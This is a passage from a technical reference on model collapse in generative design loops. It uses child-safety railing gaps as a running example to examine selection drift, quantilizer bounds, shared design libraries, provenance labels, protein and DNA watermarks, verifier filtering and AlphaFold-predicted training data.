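With equal batches, the newest one makes up about 1/t of the archive after t rounds. If 10% of every batch is real, the new real designs make up about 0.1/t of the archive. The sum of these fractions over all rounds grows without bound, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so the estimates converge. The same is true for any fixed share, however small. The real share of each batch can also shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough. A share that falls as 1/log t meets this condition, but one that falls as 1/√t shrinks too quickly.

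However, convergence can be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the average falls as 1/N, where N is the archive size. This is the same rate as with purely real data. If the generated fraction α is more than half, the squared error falls only as N^(−2(1−α)), so halving it takes 32 times as much data at α = 0.9 and about 10^15 times as much at α = 0.99.

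Without new real data, the estimates never converge to the truth, but they don't drift away from it without limit. The expected squared error of the average stays between one and two times its starting value. In a simulation that started with 20 real examples and added ten generated ones each round, this error rose by 74% and stayed there.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on small color photographs of animals and vehicles. They started with 5,000 real images and added another 5,000 images in each of eight rounds, varying the share of generated images between tests. The first model had an FID of 33.8. The table shows the final results, along with those of a model trained on only the real images in each archive.

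| Generated share of each batch | Final FID, whole archive | FID, real images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Every archive that received new real images produced a better generator than the first one, as the theory predicts. But with a generated share of 75%, all the improvement came in the first two rounds, while the theory predicts slow progress for as long as the loop runs. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method and small model may be the reason. They also ran each test only once. Knowing which images are real is most useful when they are a minority of the new images, since removing the generated ones would have improved the FID by about 3 points at a 25% share and by more than 13 points at 75%.

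### Why a steady push gets through

In all of these results, the generated data is a random sample of the model's output, so errors from different rounds are unrelated and partly cancel. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave human filtering of the outputs for future work. Kazdan and colleagues note that engineers filter training data heavily in practice, and see this as a reason for optimism. But a design tool's filter favors whatever scores well, which causes selection drift.

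The regression proof also shows why the limit disappears. The nth model differs from the truth by a sum of the form

e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

where each e is the error that one round introduces. If the errors are random and unrelated, their expected squares add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which has a limit. If every error contains the same push, the pushes themselves add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has none.

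None of these papers applies the sum to a design tool, so the calculations for the railing and the quantilizer below are this reference's own. Suppose the railing tool trains on the whole archive and measures closeness to it, and each batch is as large as the human corpus. The new designs in each round have gaps that average 5 mm wider than those in the archive. The batch from round t makes up 1/(t + 1) of the archive, so it raises the archive's average by 5/(t + 1) mm. The average gap of the new designs in round t is therefore

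80 + 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t) mm

| Round | Human share of the training data | Average gap of new designs | Share with gaps of 100 mm or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85 mm | 0.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 90.4 mm | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 94.6 mm | 14% |
| 31 | 3% | 100.1 mm | 51% |
| 83 | 1% | 105 mm | 84% |
| 227 | 0.4% | 110 mm | 98% |

When all earlier designs are kept, the average passes 100 mm in round 31, compared with round 4 when new designs replace them. Each further 5 mm takes almost three times as many rounds as the previous 5 mm. At one round a month, the average would still pass 100 mm in the third year, and one in seven new railings would be dangerous before the end of the first year.

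Keeping all earlier designs doesn't limit the drift, but it can still be safer for a long time than a policy that does. With a fixed human share of 10%, the average passes 100 mm in round 5 and eventually settles at 130 mm. A tool that accumulates designs would need more than 12,000 rounds to reach 130 mm. Giving the human designs more weight would limit the drift as well as keep it slow at the start.

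Smaller batches also help. With batches a tenth the size of the human corpus, the average passes 100 mm in round 202 instead of round 31. With batches ten times the size of the corpus, it passes 100 mm in round 14.

These figures assume the push stays at 5 mm. If the push grows with the variety of the archive, as it did for the refitted bell curve with a fixed human share, the average passes 100 mm in round 9. The drift then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds instead of its logarithm.

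Mixing in new human designs puts a limit on the drift, but the archive no longer converges to the original gaps. If a share h of every batch is new human railings with the original gaps, the average generated design settles at 80 + 5/h mm, the same value as with a fixed human share of h. At h = 0.1, the average passes 100 mm around round 85 and moves very slowly toward 130 mm. Turgeman and Tirer's result that any fixed share is enough therefore applies only when nobody selects the generated designs by score.

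Xu and colleagues also found that when a loop's estimates are biased in one direction, the batches must grow even faster to prevent collapse. This can help only if the bias shrinks as the batches get larger. A search for designs that use less steel doesn't meet this condition, because it favors wider gaps just as strongly with a million designs as with a hundred.

### The quantilizer with a growing archive

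An accumulating archive also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee more slowly. As before, let r(t) be the largest factor by which any design can be more likely in the training data than among the human designs. After t rounds, the quantilizer's next output joins t + 1 earlier batches, so the new limit is

r(t + 1) = r(t) × (t + 1 + 1/q)/(t + 2)

The table shows the limits for q = 0.1.

| Rounds completed | Replace | Accumulate |
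|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 22 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 71.5 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 16,796 |

If a harm affects one human design in a million, the guarantee stops limiting the risk in round 15 when all earlier designs are kept. It stops in round 6 when new designs replace earlier ones, and in round 9 when the human share is fixed at 50%.

The limit under accumulate grows roughly as t to the power (1/q − 1), which is the ninth power when q = 0.1. With a gentler search, where q = 0.5, the limit after t rounds is (t + 2)/2. After ten rounds that is 6, compared with 1,024 under replace.

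### Libraries that several organizations share

If several firms pool their accepted designs in one library and train their tools on it, the generated part of the library grows faster. Suppose five firms each add a batch as large as the human corpus every round, and all five tools produce gaps 5 mm wider than the library's average. The average gap in new railings then passes 100 mm in round 16 instead of round 31.

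Pooling also makes the firms' designs more alike. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, modeled a network in which each generator trains on its own real data and on the output of other generators. They showed that sharing generated data reduces the differences between the generators. They also derived a condition under which the network stabilizes, based on how much generated data each model uses and which models train on which others' output.

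Training on shared output can narrow the differences between firms' designs, which could be harmful if those differences exist for good reasons. Suppose the gaps in a home builder's railings average 80 mm, and those in a factory builder's average 120 mm. Each firm trains its tool half on its own human designs and half on a pool drawn equally from both tools' latest output. Even with no selection, the average gap settles at 90 mm for the home railings and 110 mm for the factory railings.

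One badly trained model can also spoil the models that learn from it. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent each model or data source as a point, with an arrow to every model that learns from it. A model is unstable if no path of arrows leads to it from real data or from a model that never changes. They proved that every model that learns from an unstable one, directly or through others, collapses too, meaning that its error keeps growing relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

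In one example, three models learn only from each other, and a fourth learns from both real data and one of the three. The fourth model collapses even if real data makes up most of its training set. A fixed share of human designs therefore protects a tool only if the rest of its data comes from models that are also anchored to human designs.

Adding one link between models can be enough to make every model in a network worse. Wu and colleagues simulated a network in which four models learn from each other and from a fifth, which trained on real data once and then stayed frozen. After 50 rounds, no model's error was more than five times that of a comparable model trained on real data. When they let the fifth model learn from one of the others, all five got steadily worse. The worst model's error reached more than 80 times that of the comparable model, even though one of the five was still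 receiving real data every round.

In these simulations, the models train only on the latest outputs, so a library that keeps its old designs would presumably decline more slowly. Its operator would still need to know what each contributor's model was trained on, which may not be clear from the designs.

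## Labels that record where a design came from

The operator of a shared library could use provenance labels to learn what each contributor's tool was trained on. A provenance label is attached to a design and records who or what made it, which earlier designs it came from, and which tests it passed. A design tool can write the label automatically when it creates the design, with almost no extra work, but reconstructing a label years later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Most of the evidence on how labels work and fail comes from biology and chemistry, where public databases have mixed measured and computed entries for decades.

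### What a useful label holds

The table shows a label for a hypothetical railing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Maker | Design tool, version 3; an engineer then raised the handrail |
| Parent designs | Railings 212 and 1940; model trained on the archive as it stood after round 2 |
| Generated steps since a human original | 3 |
| Tests passed | Sideways load on the handrail, in simulation |
| Time in use | 14 months, in two office buildings |

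A new design's step count is one more than the highest count among its parents. Railing 212 is a human original with a count of zero, and railing 1940 has a count of two, so a design made from both has a count of three. Adding one to the lowest count instead would give it a count of one, and any design with even one human parent would look almost human, however much of it came from the other parent.

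Step counts can reveal selection drift in a dimension that nobody thought to protect. In the railing example, the average gap is 80 mm at zero steps, 85 mm at one and 90 mm at two. With 100 railings in each group, a 5 mm difference is about seven times the typical random error, so it would stand out. A developer can run the same comparison on every dimension in the archive without knowing which ones matter to children.

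The list of parents matters when someone finds a fault. Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* that users need to know both that a computer inferred a piece of data and which data it drew on, so that they can withdraw the result if some of the source data turns out to be wrong. Medical device clearances list only immediate predecessors, so researchers had to rebuild the ancestry of surgical meshes one generation at a time.

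Parents are harder to name when a design comes from a generative model, because every design in the training data may have influenced it. Measuring that influence is still a research problem, according to Pop and colleagues. A practical label would therefore identify the model version and a stored copy of its training data.

A label that records how long a design has been in use also has to record where. Few toddlers visit office buildings, so 14 months in one without an injury is almost no evidence that a toddler can't slip through a railing.

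### Why "human or AI" and "validated" are too coarse

Suppose an engineer draws one railing but lets the tool choose the spacing of the bars. The tool then drafts a second railing, and the engineer resets its spacing to 80 mm. A label with a single "human or AI" field would probably class the first railing as human and the second as AI. For child safety, the labels should be reversed, because the spacing is what matters and a person chose it only in the second railing. A better label would record who set each of the main dimensions.

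Hybrids are already common in science. Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery*, searched the abstracts of 1.5 million preprints and 5.5 million published papers for six words that language models favor, such as "delve" and "meticulous." Use of these words rose steeply in every field after ChatGPT's release. The researchers doubt that many scientists let AI write whole papers. They suspect that scientists use it for copy-editing, which produces text that is neither wholly human nor wholly synthetic. Experimental data can be hybrid too. Databases class a DNA sequence as experimental even though software assembled it from instrument readings, and some programs fill gaps in experimental data with computed values.

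The label "validated" has a similar problem. The railing in the table passed a load test, so its owner could call it validated even though nobody tested the gaps. The label should name the test and record whether it was physical or simulated, and whether the tool could use it to search for designs. Passing a test is weaker evidence when the design was chosen from thousands because it passed than when the tool had no access to the test.

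### Which defenses depend on labels

A frozen reference set needs correct labels only once, when the developer creates it. If the developer creates it before any generated design enters the archive, the date alone is a sufficient label. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, note that data collected before generative AI spread in 2022 is almost certainly free of its output. They compare this data to steel made before the first nuclear explosions. Some sensors still require that steel because it contains so little radioactivity.

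They also warn that people can easily change a date stamp. A developer can guard against this by storing a copy of the corpus before the first round and publishing a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. A developer who starts later, with an archive that several tools have already added to, first has to separate the human-made designs from the tools' additions.

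Keeping all earlier designs requires no labels, although the image experiment by Turgeman and Tirer suggests that labels would still help. Keeping a fixed share of human-made designs is much more demanding, because it requires correct labels in every round.

### Sorting data after the fact

If nobody labeled the designs, a developer might train a classifier to recognize the generated ones. Graziani and colleagues tried this with four kinds of scientific data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and synthetic examples, so guessing scores 50%.

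| Data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Infrared spectra | 85.5% |
| Gene activity in single cells | 83.8% |
| Molecules | 78.8% |
| Scientific text | 65.9% |

These figures are probably close to the best case. The classifiers trained on labeled examples from a single generator, but an archive may contain designs from tools its owner has never heard of. The researchers also found that generators trained on more data were harder to detect, and they expect detection to get worse as generators improve.

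In another test, Graziani and colleagues trained a model to work out a molecule's structure from its infrared spectrum. The model became less accurate as the share of generated spectra in its training data rose. The researchers compare unlabeled synthetic data to retracted research, which spreads when papers continue to cite it and are then cited by others.

Voluntary tags don't solve the problem yet. As of January 2025, neither Hugging Face nor Zenodo, two large sites for sharing data, strictly enforced its tags for synthetic content. Tagged synthetic data made up 0.46% of the bytes on Hugging Face and 1.84% on Zenodo. These figures are likely underestimates because tagging depends on the habits of each research community.

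### Marking real data instead

Graziani and colleagues propose that people mark real data as well, much as governments mark banknotes and postage stamps. Each human-made item would carry a verifiable link to its author. They estimate that marking less than half of the real data produced each year could be enough to keep models robust.

The estimate is rough. It relies on measurements by Kazdan and colleagues of how the amount of real text affects language models, and the fitted relationship accounts for 59% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.59). It also concerns language models trained on random samples, so a developer can't use it to work out how many human-made railings would counter a search for wider gaps.

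The proposal to mark human designs has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the estimate. A system that checks for AI marks treats unmarked AI output as human, whereas one that checks for human marks only leaves out usable designs that engineers failed to mark. Leaving out those designs reduces precision somewhat but does not move the anchor. The weakness is that a firm could dishonestly attach a person's mark to a generated design, especially if human designs sold for more.

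### Marks that the tool builds in

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a tool adds to its output so that a program with the right key can recognize that output later. Researchers have made the most progress with proteins, where a tool can spread tiny changes over hundreds of building blocks.

*FoldMark* (2024) describes one of the first watermarks for protein structures. As Ananthaswamy explains in *Building Biosecurity Safeguards into AI for Science*, one neural network slightly changes a protein's bond lengths and angles to encode a string of, for example, 32 ones and zeros. A second network reads the string back. The string can identify the user who generated the protein, and the method can distinguish up to a million users.

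FoldMark's Princeton developers also made two watermarked proteins in the laboratory. A marked fluorescent protein glowed 98% as brightly as the natural version, and a marked gene-editing protein worked 95% as well. FoldMark read the watermark in both with more than 90% accuracy. These tests cover brightness and editing efficiency, so a careful label would name those properties rather than call the proteins "unchanged."

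*MARCO* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that adds a 64-bit code during each step of generation. In simulated tests, the method detected more than 99% of marked proteins after the researchers rotated them, cut off 30% of the chain or added random noise. Cropping and noise sharply reduced the accuracy of four rival methods, of which FoldMark was the strongest. A match requires at least 44 of the 64 bits to agree, which would happen by chance about once in 540 unmarked proteins.

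Chen and colleagues call their watermark "radioactive" because it also appears in the output of other models trained on marked proteins. They developed this feature to catch companies that copy a model, but it could also help with design archives. If a tool learns from marked designs and passes the mark on, its own designs will be recognizable as generated even if nobody labels them. But the mark might weaken in an archive that also contains many unmarked designs, and it wouldn't show how many steps a design was from a human original.

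A 64-bit mark is too short to hold a full label. Chen and colleagues report 95% bit accuracy for undamaged proteins, which means about three of the 64 bits are read incorrectly. That is accurate enough to match the mark against a list of known codes, but not to record a design's parents and test results directly. It makes the most sense to use the mark as a serial number for a complete record stored elsewhere. Chen and colleagues do something similar by registering each model's identity and a timestamp in a trusted ledger, so that nobody can claim ownership with a forged mark.

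### A watermark that passes from DNA to protein

A label is easily lost when a design changes form, for example when a builder turns a drawing into a railing and a surveyor later measures the railing for a new archive. *Securing the Language of Life* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in biology. Cells read DNA in three-letter groups called codons, each of which usually specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. The paper's first method, DNAMark, marks DNA by changing only the third letter of a codon, and only where the amino acid stays the same. Because this leaves the protein unchanged, the protein doesn't carry the mark.

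Their second method, CentralMark, favors certain choices for the second letter, which largely determines the type of amino acid. The resulting protein contains more amino acids from a favored list than chance would predict. To detect the mark, a program counts them and calculates

z = (r − Tγ)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of amino acids, r is the number on the favored list, and γ is the fraction expected by chance, which is 0.55 for proteins. An unmarked protein with 200 amino acids would have about 110 on the list, give or take 7. A count of 127 or more would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

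The table shows how many marked sequences each method detected when the researchers allowed 1% false alarms.

| Method | No edits | 5% of DNA letters replaced | 5% insertions and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNAMark | 84.5% | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| CentralMark, read from DNA | 87.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| CentralMark, read from protein | 86.8% | 82.5% | 75.9% |

An edit rate of 5% is severe compared with natural mutation, so the mark survives fairly well. But even without edits, detection misses about one marked protein in eight. Zhang and colleagues say that watermarking works much better on ordinary text because a language model can choose from tens of thousands of words, while DNA has only four letters. Strengthening the mark makes the DNA model produce repetitive strings. CentralMark also deliberately changes the protein, and the team had not yet tested the changed proteins in a laboratory.

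Google DeepMind has tested its own watermark in the laboratory. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a family of methods for synthetic biology. *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company made watermarked proteins designed to attach to three targets, including part of the coronavirus spike. These bound as often and as strongly as unmarked designs. DeepMind calls detection near-perfect but gave no rate in its announcement.

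SynthID Bio was built mainly to help companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. DeepMind also suggests that public databases could use it to flag synthetic entries when scientists submit them, which is closer to what a design archive needs. Chen and colleagues note, however, that it can't carry a multi-bit message, so it can mark a protein as generated but can't identify the designs it came from.

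### Who would have to cooperate

A watermark works only if tool developers add it and the people who receive the designs are given the key and check for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes this arrangement for DNA orders, in which the design tool embeds the mark and the DNA company uses a key to verify it and compare it with what the customer wrote on the order. The organization is also helping to develop a metadata standard for biological designs, which could supply information that a watermark leaves out.

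Developers of open-source tools are the hardest to include. In FoldMark's first version, a user could avoid the watermark by running the protein model without the extra network, so the team built the mark into the model itself in the second version. People can still use the unmarked models they have already downloaded. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that many design tools are open source, and that altering a protein may damage its mark.

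The marks can also be removed deliberately, which DeepMind lists as an unsolved problem. In *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation*, experts told Live Science that the same AI methods that add the marks can strip them out. Deliberate removal matters more for biological weapons than for drift, because most engineers who contribute to an archive have no reason to hide that they used AI. Accidental loss is the greater concern for drift.

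Accidental changes would probably erase a watermark in a railing design completely. A tool could hide a pattern in the last digits of its dimensions, such as a gap of 80.03 mm, but a drafter's rounding or normal variation in the workshop would remove it. A written label attached to the file is much simpler, and people can read it.

The law may eventually require some of this. The EU's AI Act requires AI-generated data to be marked, but Burden and colleagues wrote that the effect on the supply of uncontaminated data was not yet known. It is unclear whether the requirement covers a 3D model of a railing, and a mark that only identified the railing as AI-generated would not record its parent designs or tests. Burden and colleagues also criticize the act's data quality rules because they apply to AI developers and place no direct duty on data suppliers. As one remedy, they suggest that a trusted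 international body could hold uncontaminated data sets and charge for access.

### Labels inferred from other labels

Biological databases have had detailed labels for where their data came from for years, but the labels help little when people ignore them. When scientists discover a new protein, a program often predicts its function from a similar protein whose function is already in the database. The prediction goes into the database too, and another program may use it to make the next prediction. Biologists call this transitive annotation.

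Most of these chains start from little experimental evidence. Pop and colleagues cite a 2017 count of about 214,000 proteins in the UniProt database that had a unique code for the reaction they speed up. Experiments supported only about 7,000 of those codes, or 3%, and programs had inferred the rest.

Errors can therefore spread widely and last a long time. In the 1990s, someone misinterpreted one enzyme's function and assigned the wrong role to a group of related enzymes. The mistake was still causing errors more than 20 years later. A study of 37 well-understood enzyme families found error rates of up to 80% in some of the larger groups that contain them. Another estimated that 78% of the entries for one enzyme function were wrong.

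UniProt attaches evidence tags that separate experimental results from inferred ones. But Pop and colleagues say that many users ignore the tags or don't understand them, particularly when they feed the data into large automated analyses, and that it is unclear whether people who build training sets routinely use them. The databases also depend on submitters to describe their data correctly and can't readily check those descriptions.

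In practice, the harm to biology seems to have been limited. Pop and colleagues suggest that errors may cancel out, get lost among the correct data, or come to light in follow-up experiments. A design archive can't count on errors cancelling out or getting lost, because generated railings mislabeled as human-made all tend to have wider gaps, whereas random mistakes about enzymes may skew the data in many directions. Follow-up tests are also unlikely to reveal the problem, because somebody would have to test the feature that has changed, and people don't test for a constraint that nobody has stated.

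The amount of computed data is also growing quickly. The main American site for protein structures now offers five times as many predictions from DeepMind's AlphaFold as structures with experimental support. The InterPro database sets a good example by prominently flagging the protein family summaries that a language model wrote.

### How small label errors build up

Suppose an archive wrongly records a fraction e of its generated designs as human, and each round adds b times as many generated designs as the original human corpus holds. After t rounds, the "human" set contains the original corpus plus bet times as many mislabeled designs. The contaminated part of the set is therefore

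bet/(1 + bet)

Suppose 2% of generated designs are mislabelled as human-made. After ten rounds, generated designs make up 17% of those labelled human-made if each batch is as large as the human corpus (b = 1), and 67% if each batch is ten times as large. The share grows because each round adds more mislabelled designs while the human corpus stays the same size.

The formula can also compare ways of sorting the designs. In the table, e is the fraction of generated items that each method missed. The classifier rows assume that the classifier is equally accurate on real and generated data. None of the rows account for human designs that a method wrongly rejects, and including these would make the results somewhat worse.

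| Method | Missed (e) | Contaminated after ten rounds, b = 1 | Contaminated after ten rounds, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark with 99% detection | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Labels with a 2% error rate | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| CentralMark, read from protein | 13.2% | 57% | 93% |
| Classifier for molecules | 21.2% | 68% | 95% |
| Classifier for scientific text | 34.1% | 77% | 97% |

The classifiers are far too weak to protect a human corpus on their own. The first row has the best figures, but they hold only if every tool adds the watermark. If one generated design in ten came from a tool that doesn't, the fraction missed would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the contaminated part at b = 1 from 9% to 52%.

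Contamination removes the limit that a fixed human share puts on drift. With a human share of 50% and perfect labels, the average gap in the railing example settles at 90 mm. If 2% of the generated railings are mislabeled as human-made and each batch is ten times the size of the human corpus, the average gap reaches 97 mm by round 10, when more than a quarter of new railings have gaps of 100 mm or more. The average passes 100 mm in round 16 and keeps rising, though more and more slowly, because the "human" half of the training data is drifting too. If each batch is instead the same size as the corpus, the average stays below 100 mm for about 90 rounds.

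The quantilizer is even less tolerant of errors. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of designs needs a human share above 90% to limit its harm. If the developer sets the share at 95% and the labels are wrong 2% of the time, the true share falls below 90% after three rounds at b = 1, and the limit on harm no longer levels off.

The simplest precaution is to treat every design of unknown origin as generated. This excludes some human designs, but the loss matters little for common features. Losing half of a corpus of 1,000 human railings would raise the typical random error in the average gap from 0.16 mm to 0.22 mm, while a single round of selection moves the average gap by 5 mm. The loss matters more for rare features, because only about five of the ten railings with a lower handrail for children would remain. An engineer could search the excluded designs for such features and try to trace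 the origin of those few.

Developers can also check the labels by sampling. If an auditor traces 150 randomly chosen "human" designs back to their makers and finds that people made all of them, the developer can be 95% confident that the contaminated part is below 2%. At b = 1 and an error rate of 2%, the contaminated part would reach 2% after about one round, so an audit at the start would soon be out of date. When an audit does find a mislabeled design, the developer can use the parent records to find its descendants and correct or remove those too.

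## Deciding when a generated design may count as trusted

A correct label shows that a railing came from a design tool, but someone still has to decide whether later tools may treat it as precedent. A developer could refuse all generated designs, but a frozen reference set becomes outdated, so most working systems will probably admit some eventually. Each generated design must first pass a check, called an admission test. Research on retraining loops suggests that repeated testing moves an archive toward designs that do well on the test. If the test covers strength and weight but not child safety, making it stricter won't make the admitted railings safer for children.

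### What each kind of test adds

A test can correct an archive only if it uses information that the loop doesn't already contain.

| Test | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own confidence score | Nothing beyond the tool's training data | Any need absent from that data |
| A second model | Whatever its own training data contains | Needs absent from both data sets, and designs that exploit its errors |
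| Simulation | Known physics or chemistry | Anything the program does not calculate |
| Laboratory measurement | The behavior of a real object | Any property that nobody measures |
| Long use by people | Needs that nobody has written down | Rare or slow harms, and harms that nobody reports |

Confidence scores are usually highest for designs that resemble the training data. If the gaps in railings widened over several rounds, a tool trained on the newest railings would give its highest scores to those with wide gaps. A second model helps only if it learned from different data, so two tools trained on the same library are poor checks on each other.

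Laboratory tests catch failures that computer tests miss. In *ProHiFlo*, Wang, Cleti and Jano (2026) expect only 40–60% of the proteins that pass a standard computer test to form and fold correctly in an experiment. But laboratory tests cover only what people choose to measure, and a need that nobody thought to test for can emerge only through years of use.

### Where repeated filtering leads

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued for checking synthetic data before training on it, with the slogan "verification is all you need." Its theory covers a classifier trained on examples with some wrong labels. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that this classifier switches sharply between complete failure and perfect accuracy.

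Yi and colleagues studied what happens over many rounds when the verifier, the person or program that accepts or rejects each example, is itself slightly wrong. Their model learns a list of numbers θ that predicts an outcome y from features x. The verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts an example if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r sets how strict it is and σ_c allows for noise. It answers only yes or no. The distance between θ_c and the truth is the verifier's bias.

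Filtering can help at first because removing outliers reduces random error. In the long run, though, the model's estimate converges to θ_c, and a stricter verifier changes only how fast it gets there. Unless the verifier is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a good verifier filtered that output, the digits became sharp and looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, they degraded badly.

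In the railing example, suppose an inspector's checklist treats 90 mm as the ideal gap, although gaps in human designs average 80 mm. Nobody favors saving steel, and the tool refits a bell curve to the accepted railings each round, keeping the usual 5 mm spread. After ten rounds, the average gap reaches 89.5 mm if the inspector accepts gaps within 10 mm of the ideal, but only 85.6 mm if the inspector accepts gaps within 15 mm. Both averages eventually settle at 90 mm. A checklist centered on 80 mm would have kept the average there.

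Two recent filters take their center from the original data, so they are versions of a frozen reference. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes images with the internal features of the first model, which was trained only on real images. Over six generations of retraining, these features separated different kinds of image less and less clearly. The filter therefore trains a classifier on the features of real images and discards images that the classifier sorts with low confidence. It outperformed other methods on several image collections without new human labels. But it removes only images that look unrealistic, so it would not catch a railing with 100 mm gaps, which looks realistic.

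Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose the other filter in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*. People or a program label good examples in the first few rounds, and the filter then selects data that pulls each new estimate back toward those examples. Filtering must reduce the squared error to at most (1 − c) times its previous value, where c is between 0 and 1. The researchers prove that the error then shrinks to zero, and present this as a solution for fixed sample sizes. However, the proof assumes that each round's random error averages zero and shrinks toward zero over time. With a fixed sample size, the random error doesn't normally shrink, and a search that always favors wider gaps keeps it from averaging zero.

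Such a filter could still limit selection drift. If the search widens gaps by 5 mm each round and the filter then halves their distance from the human average, the accepted gaps settle at 5 mm wider than that average. This works only if the filter measures gap width.

### When people do the choosing

In many loops, a generated design counts as trusted if a person chose it. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and the JourneyDB data set collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when the next model trains on such choices. They assume that a user sees K options and picks option x with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where the reward r(x) measures how much users like x.

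When K is large, each round multiplies the probability of every design x by e^(r(x)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the multiplier is e^(t·r(x)). Maximizing the reward minus β times the divergence from the original model would give the same distribution at β = 1/t. The pull toward the original designs is therefore half as strong after two rounds as after one, and a tenth as strong after ten, even though no setting has changed. If the reward has an upper limit, the average reward eventually reaches the highest reward among designs the original model can produce, and designs with lower rewards disappear.

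Suppose clients compare pairs of railings whose gaps differ by 5 mm, and choose the wider, cheaper one 73% of the time. This corresponds to a reward that rises by 0.2 per millimeter. If the gaps have a spread of 5 mm and clients have many options per choice, the average gap widens by 0.2 × 5² = 5 mm each round. The spread stays the same, because multiplying a bell curve by an exponential factor shifts it without narrowing it. Client choice can therefore produce the steady drift in the railing example without any new source of variation, at least until the gaps reach the widest the tool can draw. With only two options per choice, the average gap widens by 1.8 mm in the first round.

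Mixing in the original designs limits the shift but doesn't remove it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward stays above its starting level in every later round. Picking one option from K makes a design at most K times as likely, so the quantilizer calculation applies with K in place of 1/q. If clients choose one railing from four, the limit on harm stays finite only if the human share is above 75%.

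This theory treats people's tastes as fixed, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models preferences that change along with the generator. Clients who get used to 95 mm gaps, for example, may come to find 80 mm gaps heavy and old-fashioned. The paper proposes choosing the reference data and its weight together so that tastes and designs settle near an intended point, which somebody would still have to choose.

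### A strict test with a requirement missing

The verifier that Yi and colleagues analyze has a target value for every number the model learns, but a real admission test has target values or limits only for the properties it checks. If gap width isn't one of those properties, the test doesn't correct the gaps, and the 5 mm push continues at the same rate however precisely the test measures strength.

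A stricter test can even speed up the drift. Suppose a railing's weight depends only on its gap width, and the test admits the lightest railings. Admitting the lightest 38% raises the average gap by 5 mm a round, while admitting only the lightest 10% raises it by 8.8 mm. An engineer who tightened this limit to keep out mediocre designs would make the railings more dangerous.

### Predicted protein structures as training data

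Protein design offers the best evidence on what happens when computed examples pass a confidence test and join the training data. Unlike a collection of railings, its original corpus consists mainly of experimentally measured structures of natural proteins, held in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Evolution and physics shaped these proteins, so the evidence concerns lost physical detail rather than lost human needs.

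In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) matched about 20,000 experimental structures with AlphaFold's predictions for the same proteins. They kept only predictions with a confidence score above 70 out of 100. The predicted and experimental structures differed by about 0.2 ångströms on average, much less than the length of a typical chemical bond.

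They then trained models for inverse folding, which means choosing a sequence of amino acids that will fold into a given shape. The score is the share of amino acids that match the natural protein. On experimental test structures, models trained on experimental data scored 34–44%, while models trained on the predictions scored 17–28%. PiFold's score fell from 43.76% to 17.16%. Models that scored higher when trained on experimental data tended to drop more, perhaps because they learned the quirks of the predictions more thoroughly.

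The predicted structures have bond angles that cluster more tightly around the usual values than those of real proteins, with fewer unusual angles. Checking any single structure would reveal almost nothing wrong, because the problem is in the collection as a whole. An admission test for railings should therefore compare each batch with the human corpus, as well as check each railing individually.

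Tan and colleagues also trained a network to repair deliberately damaged experimental structures and used it to correct the predictions. The table shows the results on a second set of experimental structures.

| Inverse-folding model | Experimental data | Predictions | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 32.6% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| GraphTrans | 32.8% | 27.1% | 30.6% |
| GVP | 34.8% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
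| ProteinMPNN | 42.3% | 26.5% | 35.2% |
| PiFold | 43.7% | 17.7% | 35.4% |

The correction recovered 55–68% of the loss. It was possible only because the experimental structures still existed separately from the predictions. The study covers one generation of predictions, so it doesn't show how far a longer loop would drift. Matching natural sequences also doesn't establish that the designed proteins work.

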